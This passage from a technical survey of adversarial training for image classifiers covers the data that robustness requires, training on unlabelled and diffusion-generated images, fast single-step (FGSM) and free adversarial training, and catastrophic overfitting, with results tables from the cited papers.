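$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

Each entry of $\hat w$ differs from the matching entry of θ by an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. These errors mostly cancel on an ordinary test example, because its noise is independent of them. An attacker can make them add up by moving every entry of the example against the sign of the matching weight. When the errors are large, this lowers the score by roughly $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$, while the average score is about $d$. The learner therefore needs $n$ to exceed about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$ to withstand the attack. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, which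 is about as much noise as a learner with a single example can tolerate, so the required $n$ grows with $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

A CIFAR-10 image has $d$ = 3,072 values. If every entry of θ is 1 or −1 and σ = 4.8, one training example gives a natural error of about 1%, but an attack with ε = 0.25 raises the error to almost 50%. Five examples bring the error under attack below 1%. A factor of five is modest, so the model explains why robustness needs more data but does not predict how many photographs a neural network needs.

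A real network shows a similar gap. When Schmidt and colleagues used PGD training on CIFAR-10, the network classified almost every training image correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it had trouble generalising mainly under attack. The gap was small on MNIST, which they attribute to thresholding, since it removes small changes without needing more data.

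### Unlabelled photographs

A classifier needs labels to learn which class an image belongs to, but not to learn that its answer should stay the same when the image changes slightly. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used this idea to make up for a shortage of labelled images with unlabelled ones. In the two-class model, the learner trains a classifier on a few labelled examples, uses it to label many others, and averages those to get $\hat w$. If a third of these pseudo-labels are wrong, the wrong ones cancel half of the right ones, and about a third of θ remains in the average. The random errors shrink as the number of examples grows, so $\hat w$ still points in nearly the right direction.

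Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10's training data from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, leaving out any that were close to a CIFAR-10 test image. They labelled the new images with an ordinary classifier, then used TRADES to train a 28-layer wide residual network on the old and new images together. The network kept 62.5% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Its clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 84.9%. Adding only a fifth of the extra images gave about half the gain.

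A network trained on the same images without attacks reached 96.4% clean accuracy but had no robustness, so more data alone is not a defence. On SVHN at 4/255, adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised accuracy under PGD from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using their true labels instead raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves.

### How to train on generated images

80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available, because its creators withdrew it over offensive content. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, and Rebuffi and colleagues in closely related work, replaced collected images with generated ones. Their procedure has three steps:

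1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, without outside data.
2. Generate a million images, 100,000 for each class, and label them with the ordinary classifier, which is 95.68% accurate on the test set.
3. Train a robust classifier on batches that mix real and generated images, and attack both kinds.

If $\hat y(x)$ is the ordinary classifier's label for a generated image, the objective is

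$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal B_\epsilon(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal B_\epsilon(x)}L(\theta,x',\hat y(x))\Big].$$

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a million generated images and set α, the share of real images, to 0.3. They kept each epoch at 50,000 images, with 15,000 real and 35,000 generated, so it took no longer than usual. Over 400 epochs, the network saw each real image about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times.

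As with collected images, the attacks in step 3 are essential. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that models trained only on generated images were much more vulnerable to adversarial examples than models trained on real images.

### How the same 50,000 photographs can help

Generated images help a robust classifier even when the generator was trained on the same photographs as the classifier. This is surprising, because the generator's only information about the classes comes from those photographs and its own design. The photographs are evidently enough to train a realistic image generator and an accurate ordinary classifier, though they are too few for PGD training. The generator can therefore produce additional images for the ordinary classifier to label. The robust classifier trains on these images and learns to keep its predictions stable around them.

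Gowal and colleagues argued that the added images should be varied and should not duplicate the training set. To measure this, they took 10,000 images from each of several sources and found each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same source. They measured distance using the features of a standard classifier. With a perfect generator, each of the three groups would supply a third of the neighbours. The sources included a diffusion model (DDPM), two generative adversarial networks (BigGAN and StyleGAN2) and a variational autoencoder (VDVAE). The simplest source was a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, which produced blurry images.

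| Source | Nearest to training image (%) | Nearest to test image (%) | Nearest to own kind (%) | FID | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 90.34 | 3.91 | 5.75 | 7.71 | not reported |
| Gaussian | 0.13 | 0.22 | 99.65 | 117.62 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 11.97 | 12.14 | 75.89 | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 14.97 | 14.81 | 70.22 | 13.78 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13 | 27.22 | 44.65 | 2.57 | 58.17 |
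| DDPM | 29.29 | 29.17 | 41.54 | 3.15 | 60.73 |

FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a 28-layer wide residual network at 8/255, which averaged 54.44% without generated images.

Mixup's images stay close to the training set, which may be why mixup adds so little to adversarial training. Among the generators, robust accuracy rises as the neighbours become more evenly spread. FID predicts robust accuracy less well, since StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but adds only 3.73 points, compared with DDPM's 6.29. Five generators are too few to show which property matters, although *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also found diffusion models much more useful than generative adversarial networks.

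The images don't need to be realistic. Gowal and colleagues proved that a network of unlimited capacity could learn to be robust from any source that covers all realistic images, as long as the labels are accurate and the source never produces adversarial examples. The blurry Gaussian images are weak evidence for this. They added 0.93 points, about twice the variation between runs, but only at the best of several mixing ratios. Smaller networks depend more on realism. When 99% of the training images were Gaussian and 1% came from BigGAN, an 18-layer network scored 17.37 points below a 70-layer one on attacked BigGAN images.

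Label errors matter less than one might expect. With an ordinary classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, the 28-layer network still reached 58.15%.

To test whether a better generator helps, Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model with an FID of 1.97 on CIFAR-10, compared with DDPM's 3.17. With a million generated images, the 28-layer network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.35%, up from 60.73% with DDPM. Image quality may not explain all of this gain. EDM generated each image for a requested class, so the labels no longer depended on a classifier, and they kept only the best-scoring fifth of five million images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also suggest that quality may not be the essential factor, and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

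Generated images also give the network less opportunity to memorise its training data. Wang and colleagues report that EDM's images eliminated robust overfitting. In their longest run with 50 million generated images, four fifths of each batch was generated, and the network saw each generated image fewer than twice on average. In an ordinary run of 200 epochs, a network sees every photograph 200 times.

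The Tiny-ImageNet results suggest that generated images also help by adding information from photographs outside the original training set. Robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 23.40% with a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, and to 31.30% with one trained on all of ImageNet. Both runs used a million generated images, the same batch size and the same number of epochs, so the generator's additional photographs probably explain most of the difference, although the share of real images in each batch also differed.

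### The rise in AutoAttack scores

The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are easiest to compare on the 70-layer wide residual network that several groups used:

| Work | Generator | Generated images | Epochs | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | none | 0 | 200 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | DDPM | 1 million | 800 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| Gowal and colleagues | DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74 | 66.11 |
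| Wang and colleagues | EDM | 1 million | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| Wang and colleagues | EDM | 5 million | 800 | 92.58 | 67.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Generated images account for only part of the 13.55-point rise. CutMix with weight averaging had already brought this design to 60.07% without them. The runs with more images were also longer. On the 28-layer network, 20 million images and 2,400 epochs gave 67.31%, while 50 million images and 1,600 epochs gave 67.17%, so more images do not replace longer training.

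Clean accuracy rose by about eight points over the same period, which supports the view that much of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes from a shortage of data. Wang and colleagues' best result was also four points above the 66.58% reached by the best published network that had used additional real photographs.

The gains on other datasets vary. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues raised the best AutoAttack accuracy without outside data from 34.64% to 42.67%. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points at 4/255. Huang and colleagues later made larger gains on ImageNet with four million generated images, raising a pretrained convolutional network from 49.40% to 54.34% and a transformer from 51.62% to 54.88%.

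Later work increased the scale further. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same method in a 2024 study of scaling laws, which relate a network's accuracy to the resources used to train it. The highest AutoAttack accuracy among the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel collected from RobustBench in 2026 was 75.28%.

### Using the diffusion model's internal representations

A diffusion model also contains information that its finished images do not show directly. To remove noise from a picture, it computes internal representations, lists of numbers that describe the picture's content. Huang and colleagues use these to guide the robust classifier. During training, they give a slightly noisy copy of each image to a frozen diffusion model and record its internal representation $h_{\text{diff}}$. The classifier receives the adversarial version of the image, and a small additional network $g$ converts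 its representation $h_{\text{class}}$ to the same form. The objective becomes

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}-\lambda\cos\big(g(h_{\text{class}}),\,h_{\text{diff}}\big),\qquad\lambda=1.2,$$

so the loss falls as the two representations become more alike. The finished classifier works without the diffusion model, so labelling an image takes no extra computation.

With 20 million generated images, this raised the 28-layer network's AutoAttack accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86% and its clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%. With 50 million, it raised a vision transformer's AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. These gains are small but larger than the variation between runs.

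To check whether the noisy input was responsible, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model's representations with those of a network trained to classify noisy images. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62% with the classifier's representations, 63.35% without any guidance, and 64.09% with the diffusion model's representations. Learning to generate images therefore seems to matter. But the representations are not robust enough to be a defence by themselves. The diffusion-based classifiers of Yagoda and colleagues lost much of their accuracy when Huang and colleagues attacked them with gradients averaged over the random noise.

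Huang and colleagues describe the representations and the generated images as complementary, but the results for wide residual networks suggest that their benefits also overlap. The representations raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.44 points without generated images, 0.74 points with a million and 0.55 points with 20 million. The trend is only approximate because the networks and training lengths differed. Still, a classifier seems to gain less from a diffusion model's representations when it is trained on many of that model's images.

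### Similarity to the test images

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, object that a very large supply of generated images blurs the boundary between training and test data, which may inflate measured robust accuracy. If some generated images closely resemble test images, the classifier has in effect trained on part of the test set. As evidence of this bias, Pan and Yao cite *Rethinking RobustBench*, a 2025 paper they wrote with two colleagues.

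The generators behind the main CIFAR-10 results learned only from training images, so they could not copy test images directly. The nearest-neighbour experiment also gives no sign of copying. DDPM's images were nearest to a training image in 29.29% of cases and to a test image in 29.17%. These shares are nearly equal, as they would be for a perfect generator. Resemblance to test images is therefore partly a sign that the generator has learned what CIFAR-10 photographs look like. But the shares don't measure how close the images are, and a few near-copies would hardly change them. Near-copies of test images could arise if the training set contained photographs very similar to some in the test set.

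The risk is greater for generators trained on outside data. Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so a generator trained on ImageNet may have learned from some of the Tiny-ImageNet test photographs, which makes the score of 31.30% less reliable.

Carmon and colleagues guarded against the problem by removing collected images that were close to the test set, and the same filter would work for generated images. To measure the bias, one could remove the generated images closest to the test set, retrain, and compare the result with that of retraining after removing the same number at random. Testing the classifiers on newly collected photographs would show whether their robustness extends beyond CIFAR-10.

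Even if the bias proves small, generated images make training methods harder to compare. Adding a million of them can gain more than six points, while many of the penalties and augmentations used in adversarial training differ by only one or two. Pan and Yao therefore ban extra data from their benchmark.

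## Fast adversarial training by Wong, Rice and Kolter

PGD training, with or without generated images, spends most of its computation on attacks. Single-step training needs only a quarter as many passes through the network as training with seven PGD steps, but it had a bad reputation after Mądry and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained this way had no accuracy under PGD attacks.

In 2020, Wong and colleagues argued that researchers had given up on FGSM too early. They claimed that FGSM training is as effective as PGD training if each attack starts from a random point in the perturbation ball, and they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the family of methods known as fast adversarial training to this work. The random start makes FGSM training work on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. But PGD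 training still produces more robust classifiers when both methods use the same training recipe, and most of the speed-up comes from the recipe.

### Free adversarial training

A year earlier, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, had found another way to avoid the cost of PGD. PGD training runs separate backward passes for the attack and for the weight update. A single backward pass can produce both the gradient for the pixels and the gradient for the weights, and free adversarial training uses both:

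1. Add the current change δ to a batch of images, and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient. Move δ by the full ε along the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it back into the ball.
3. Repeat this m times on the same batch, so that each image receives an attack of several steps.
4. Keep δ as the starting point for the next batch.

Every weight update takes two passes, as in ordinary training. To keep the number of updates the same as well, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, the network goes through the training set an eighth as often but sees each batch eight times in a row. Too much repetition lowers clean accuracy. These are their results for a 32-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

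| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matches PGD-7 in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, it had higher accuracy than PGD-7 both on clean images (62.13% vs. 59.87%) and under PGD-20 (25.88% vs. 22.76%).

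Wong and colleagues were puzzled that free training carries δ over from one batch to the next. There is little reason to expect the worst change for a photograph of a truck to suit the photograph of a cat that replaces it. They suspected that free training worked simply because its attacks started somewhere other than the original image. If so, a random starting point should work just as well, without repeating batches.

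### The algorithm

Fast adversarial training handles each batch as follows:

1. Draw a random change η for each image, with every entry uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass at x + η to get the pixel gradient, and take one sign step of size α = 1.25ε.
3. Clip every entry of the result to between −ε and ε.
4. Run another forward and backward pass on the altered image, and update the weights.

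The change that the network trains on is therefore

$$\delta=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big).$$

At ε = 8/255, the step size is 10 brightness levels. For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 might have a random start at 97. If the gradient is positive, the value rises to 107, which needs no clipping. If the gradient is negative, it falls to 87 and is clipped to 92. From a start at 103, a positive gradient would raise the value to 113, which would be clipped to the limit of 108.

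The step size α determines how many values end at the limit. A value reaches the limit if its random start is within α of it in the direction of the step. The starts are uniform over a range of 16, so a step of 8 moves half of the values to the limit, a step of 10 moves five eighths, and a step of 16 moves all of them.

Single-step training needs two backward passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, so an epoch takes about as long as two epochs of ordinary or free training. The measured times agree with this count. On the same graphics card, an epoch took 13.08 seconds for free training, 25.36 for single-step training and 104.94 for PGD-7, which use a total of 2, 4 and 16 forward and backward passes per update, respectively.

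### The cyclic learning rate and mixed precision

Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary networks quickly. The techniques are unrelated to adversarial examples and work with PGD training too.

A cyclic learning rate rises linearly from 0 to a maximum, then falls linearly back to 0. In a 30-epoch run with a maximum of 0.2, it reaches 0.2 at epoch 15. Smith and Topin (2017), in *Super-Convergence*, had found that a single cycle with a large maximum could train networks about ten times faster than the usual schedules. They argued that large learning rates act as regularisation, so the designer has to weaken other forms of it. Wong and colleagues raised the maximum until the training loss diverged, then used a value just below that point. This gave 0.2 for FGSM and PGD training and 0.04 for free training.

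Mixed precision saves time within each pass. Networks usually store numbers in 32 bits (FP32). Mixed-precision training does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits (FP16), which recent graphics cards can process much faster on dedicated circuits (tensor cores). Micikevicius and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), found that it roughly halves memory use. Lower precision causes two problems, each with its own remedy:

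- Small weight updates can vanish. FP16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. The remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 and apply the updates there. Without this copy, a speech-recognition network lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms.
- Small gradients can round to zero. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor. The training program divides by the constant again before it updates the weights.

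A vanished gradient would also matter in adversarial training because the sign of zero is zero, so a pixel whose gradient rounds to zero would stay at its random start. Wong and colleagues report no such problem on CIFAR-10, where they turned off loss scaling because it slightly slowed training. They used a setting that *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes as "almost FP16", with 16-bit weights and data and an FP32 master copy. For ImageNet they chose a more cautious setting that keeps the weights in FP32.

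### Starting points and step sizes on CIFAR-10

To find out which changes to FGSM training mattered, Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network in several ways, with the same fast recipe and 30 epochs each time. They tested every version with 50 PGD steps of size 2/255 and ten random restarts, at ε = 8/255. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Starting point | Step size | Clean (%) | PGD-50 (%) |
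|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Change from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

Starting from the original image, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, gives no robustness. Using the previous batch's perturbation as the start gives almost as much robustness as a random start, which supports the suspicion about free training. The starting point only has to differ from the original image and need not be a good guess at an adversarial example.

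The step size matters just as much. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, and above 11/255 it fell to zero. The recommended step is therefore the most robust one, but a slightly larger one removes all robustness. Clean accuracy can't be used to detect this failure, because the two networks with no robustness have clean accuracies of 85.18% and 86.05%, both higher than that of the most robust network.

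In these failures, the network is fairly robust early in training, then loses all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs while its accuracy on FGSM examples keeps improving. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it was why earlier researchers thought FGSM training could not work.

### A proof for small MNIST networks

A defence trained on such a weak attack may appear robust only because of gradient masking. For small enough networks, mixed-integer linear programming can check this by computing robust accuracy exactly. A ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is known, so linear constraints and one binary variable per ReLU can describe the whole network. A solver then either finds an adversarial example in the ball or proves that there are none.

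Wong and colleagues applied it to MNIST networks with convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 units. They trained one network with single steps and another with 40-step PGD, both at ε = 0.3:

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD, ε = 0.1 (%) | Verified, ε = 0.1 (%) | PGD, ε = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.20 | 97.66 | 96.7 | 89.90 |
| FGSM, random start | 99.20 | 97.53 | 96.8 | 88.77 |

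The verified accuracies are practically equal, and PGD missed adversarial examples for at most about 1% of images. The single-step network's robustness at ε = 0.1 is therefore real. But this is only a third of the radius used in training, and the verification problem at ε = 0.3 was too large for the solver.

The gap in robustness between the two methods at that radius may be larger than the gap in their PGD scores. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released single-step network, its accuracy fell from 88.77% to 82.93%, mostly because of the gradient-free Square Attack. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost only about one point, falling to 88.50%. That network is much larger, and Croce and Hein did not test the small PGD network from the table, so network size could explain part of the difference.

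### ImageNet and the missing PGD comparison

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues added two more techniques from DAWNBench. They removed weight decay from the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values, and they began training on small images before moving to larger ones. The 15 epochs took about 12 hours on four graphics cards. They compared their 50-layer residual network only with free training at m = 4, again under 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

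| Radius | Training | Clean (%) | PGD-50 (%) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM, random start | 60.90 | 43.43 | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | Free | 64.37 | 43.28 | 52.20 |
| 4/255 | FGSM, random start | 55.45 | 30.18 | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free | 60.42 | 31.08 | 52.20 |

Robust accuracy is about the same, but the single-step networks have lower clean accuracy, by 3.5 points at 2/255 and 5 points at 4/255. The times slightly overstate the speed advantage of single-step training because free training ran in full precision. With mixed precision, free training took 38.76 hours. When it also used all the other fast techniques and the same amount of computation as single-step training, its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell to 27.81%. Wong and colleagues caution that they did not tune the techniques for free training, and that more epochs might have recovered the lost accuracy.

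The single-step network roughly equals free training on ImageNet, so it is probably some way behind PGD training. Shafahi and colleagues had compared free training, their own method, with two-step PGD training at 4/255. The PGD network had 36.3% accuracy under a 100-step attack, compared with 31.8% for the free network, and 64.1% accuracy on clean images, compared with 60.2%. The PGD network took about three and a half times as long to train.

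### Is it as robust as PGD training?

On CIFAR-10 there is a direct comparison. In the table, "fast recipe" means the cyclic learning rate and mixed precision with an 18-layer network, while the 2017 and 2019 networks are the wide ones from the original work. All robust accuracies are for PGD attacks at ε = 8/255, but the attacks differ:

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Test attack | Time (minutes) |
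|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start, fast recipe | 83.81 | 46.06 | 50 steps, 10 restarts | 12.17 |
| PGD-7, 2017 network | 87.30 | 45.80 | 20 steps, no restarts | 4,965.71 |
| PGD-7, fast recipe | 82.46 | 50.69 | 50 steps, 10 restarts | 68.80 |
| Free (m = 8), 2019 network | 85.96 | 46.33 | 20 steps, 10 restarts | 785 |
| Free (m = 8), fast recipe | 78.38 | 46.18 | 50 steps, 10 restarts | 20.91 |

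The claim of parity rests on the 2017 figure of 45.80%. That network had a different architecture and a much longer training schedule, and it was tested against a weaker attack, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. The weaker attack makes little difference to the comparison. Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 44.04% for the 2017 network, 43.21% for the released single-step network and 41.47% for the released free network. Single-step training therefore came within one percentage point of the best-known PGD network in a small fraction of the training time.

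PGD-7 with the fast recipe is the fairer comparison. It is 4.63 points more robust than single-step training and only 1.35 points less accurate on clean images. It trained for 40 epochs instead of 30, but the extra training is unlikely to explain the gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, repeated the comparison with the same kind of network and five random seeds. They measured robust accuracy of 45.60% for single-step training with early stopping and 50.48% for ten-step PGD training, with a spread of about 0.2 points in each case.

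Wong and colleagues report the 50.69% in their results, yet they call single-step training "as effective as PGD-based training" in their abstract. Their results support a narrower claim, that FGSM training with a random start produces models as robust as PGD training did in 2017. The fast recipe had since improved PGD training by almost five points, even on a smaller network, perhaps partly because a run of 40 epochs leaves little time for robust overfitting.

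The gap also appears when the attacker is limited by the Euclidean (l2) length of the change. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, adapted the algorithm to this norm by drawing the starting point from the l2 ball and stepping along the gradient instead of its sign. They trained 50-layer networks for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet whose classes were merged into broad groups such as dogs and birds. Training took about a third as long as with seven PGD steps. The single-step networks were more accurate than the PGD networks under small changes and less accurate under large ones, as one would expect if a single step finds weaker adversarial examples to train on.

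### Where the speed-up comes from

Wong and colleagues also measured how long each method needs to reach 45% robust accuracy. For the fast versions, they looked for the smallest number of epochs that was enough. For comparison, they ran the original PGD and free code in full on the same type of graphics card:

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456.22 | 4,965.71 |
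| Free (m = 8), original code | 205 | 197.77 | 674.39 |
| PGD-7, fast recipe | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free (m = 8), fast recipe | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| FGSM, random start, fast recipe | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

From the original PGD code to single-step training, the time falls from more than three days to about six minutes, a factor of 783. This factor splits into two parts:

$$\frac{4965.71}{6.34}=\frac{4965.71}{17.49}\times\frac{17.49}{6.34}\approx284\times2.8.$$

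The fast recipe alone makes PGD training 284 times faster than the original, and replacing seven attack steps with one adds a factor of only 2.8. A single-step epoch is about four times as fast as a PGD-7 epoch, but single-step training needs 15 epochs where PGD needs ten. With the fast recipe, free training takes as long as PGD because it makes the same number of passes, in 80 epochs of two passes per batch rather than ten epochs of 16.

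The cyclic learning rate and mixed precision explain only part of the factor of 284, which is the product of a factor of about 20 from running fewer epochs and about 14 from faster epochs. The original code trains a wide residual network, which needs far more computation per image than the 18-layer network in the fast runs. On ImageNet, with the network unchanged, mixed precision made training only 1.2 times as fast for the single-step method and 1.35 times as fast for free training. The mixed-precision setting for CIFAR-10 was more aggressive and may have given a larger speedup, but the smaller network is probably responsible for most of the factor of 14.

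The drop from 205 epochs to ten is also partly due to how they counted. The fast runs were as short as they could be while still reaching the 45% target, whereas the original code ran its full schedule regardless of when it first passed 45%. A shorter run of the original code might also have reached the target.

Single-step training is still useful. A 2.8-fold speedup saves only 11 minutes on CIFAR-10, but it could save days on ImageNet. The choice depends on the accuracy a designer needs. Single-step training is the quickest way to reach 45%, while PGD-7 reaches 50.69% but takes 69 minutes.

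### Covering the whole ball

Wong and colleagues attributed the success of the random start to the variety of examples it produces. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel value by exactly ε or −ε, so the network never trains on changes in between. It can then learn to resist changes of those exact sizes and remain vulnerable to smaller ones. With a random start and a step of 2ε, every change again ends at ε or −ε, and training also fails. On this view, the training examples have to span the entire ball.

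They supported this by comparing the adversarial examples that PGD found for different networks. More of the pixel changes were well inside the limit for a network that had suffered catastrophic overfitting than for a robust network, where most ended near the limit.

They also took apart an earlier randomised method, R+FGSM, which Tramèr and colleagues had proposed in 2017. R+FGSM first moves every pixel value up or down at random by ε/2 and then takes a sign step of ε/2, so each value ends up changed by −ε, 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 with each combination of start and step size, using ten random seeds:

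| Random start | Step size | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 up or down (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06 |
| 0.15 up or down | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48 |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40 |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75 |

The uniform start makes the greatest difference, and the larger step helps only with it. The large spread for R+FGSM suggests that some of its runs collapsed while others did not, so a researcher who trained only one network could have concluded either that the method works or that it fails.

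The evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a uniform start changes more than the variety of the examples. The best step size on CIFAR-10 is slight evidence against it. From a random start, a step of 10/255 always moves a value at least 2/255 away from the original, so training never includes smaller changes. A step of 8/255 can produce changes of every size, yet the resulting network is two points less robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion soon refuted the explanation with a direct experiment.

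### Stopping before the collapse

Catastrophic overfitting is easy to detect. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attack a single batch of training images with five steps of PGD. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops, they stop training and keep the network from before the collapse. The check adds almost no computation, since it uses one batch of 128 images and an epoch has about 390 batches.

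Early stopping recovered some robustness in the runs that had ended with none. FGSM from the original image reached 38.86% robust accuracy, and a random start with a step of 16/255 reached 40.38%, compared with 46.06% for the recommended version. Clean accuracy was about 71%, some 15 points lower than after a full run. This may be because both runs stopped about two thirds to three quarters of the way through, judging by their training times. The cyclic learning rate was then still at half its maximum or more, so the networks missed most of the small updates that normally end training.

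The recommended version did not need the check at ε = 8/255, but this depends on the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the robust accuracy of single-step training with the same relative step size collapses to 0% at ε = 10/255.

The attack used for the check must also be strong enough. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a collapse batch by batch and tested the network with weak and strong attacks. Its accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was already defeating it, so a check with three small steps would have shown an improvement. Five steps are safer, but Pan's result is a reason to use ten. Running ten steps on a single batch would still add very little to the training time.

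## Why single-step training collapses, and the repairs

Single-step training can collapse because a single gradient step is a good attack only while the loss changes almost linearly around each image, and the loss surface can suddenly bend during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached this explanation after testing a weaker one from the same year. Wong and colleagues had believed that single-step training works when its examples fill the whole ball of allowed changes, and collapses when they do not. Most later work accepts Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding, but researchers still disagree about what bends the surface and how best to prevent it.

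### The collapse in numbers

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, within a single epoch, the network changed as follows on the test images:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, FGSM was almost as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. After the collapse, FGSM barely harmed the network, so the network was in effect training on harmless images.

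Gradient alignment measures how much the direction of the gradient varies around an image:

$$\mathbb E_{\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big)\Big],$$

where η is a random change drawn uniformly from the ε ball. The value is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball, and close to 0 if the gradients at different points are nearly at right angles.

FGSM finds the worst image for a linear approximation of the loss. This is guaranteed to be the worst image for the real loss only if the gradient stays the same throughout the ball. Suppose that the loss at a distance of $t$ brightness steps along the FGSM direction is

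$$1+0.4t-0.05t^2.$$

At $t=0$ the slope is 0.4, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 4.2 at the limit of 8. The actual loss there is 1.0, the same as for the original image. The loss on this path peaks at 1.8 at $t=4$, which PGD's smaller steps could find.

FGSM works at first because networks start training with well-aligned gradients. The residual network's gradient alignment was 0.85 before training began. For a randomly initialised network with one convolutional layer, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 when the network has enough filters and image patches.

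### Why the random start helps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training needs examples from the whole ball by modifying ten-step PGD training. After each attack, they set every pixel change to ε or −ε, so the network trained only on the corners of the ball. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Plain FGSM also uses only corners, but its robust accuracy was 0.00%. Training therefore does not need examples from inside the ball, as long as the attack finds corners with a high loss.

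Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the change. For a step size α between 0 and 2ε, they proved that the root-mean-square length of the change is

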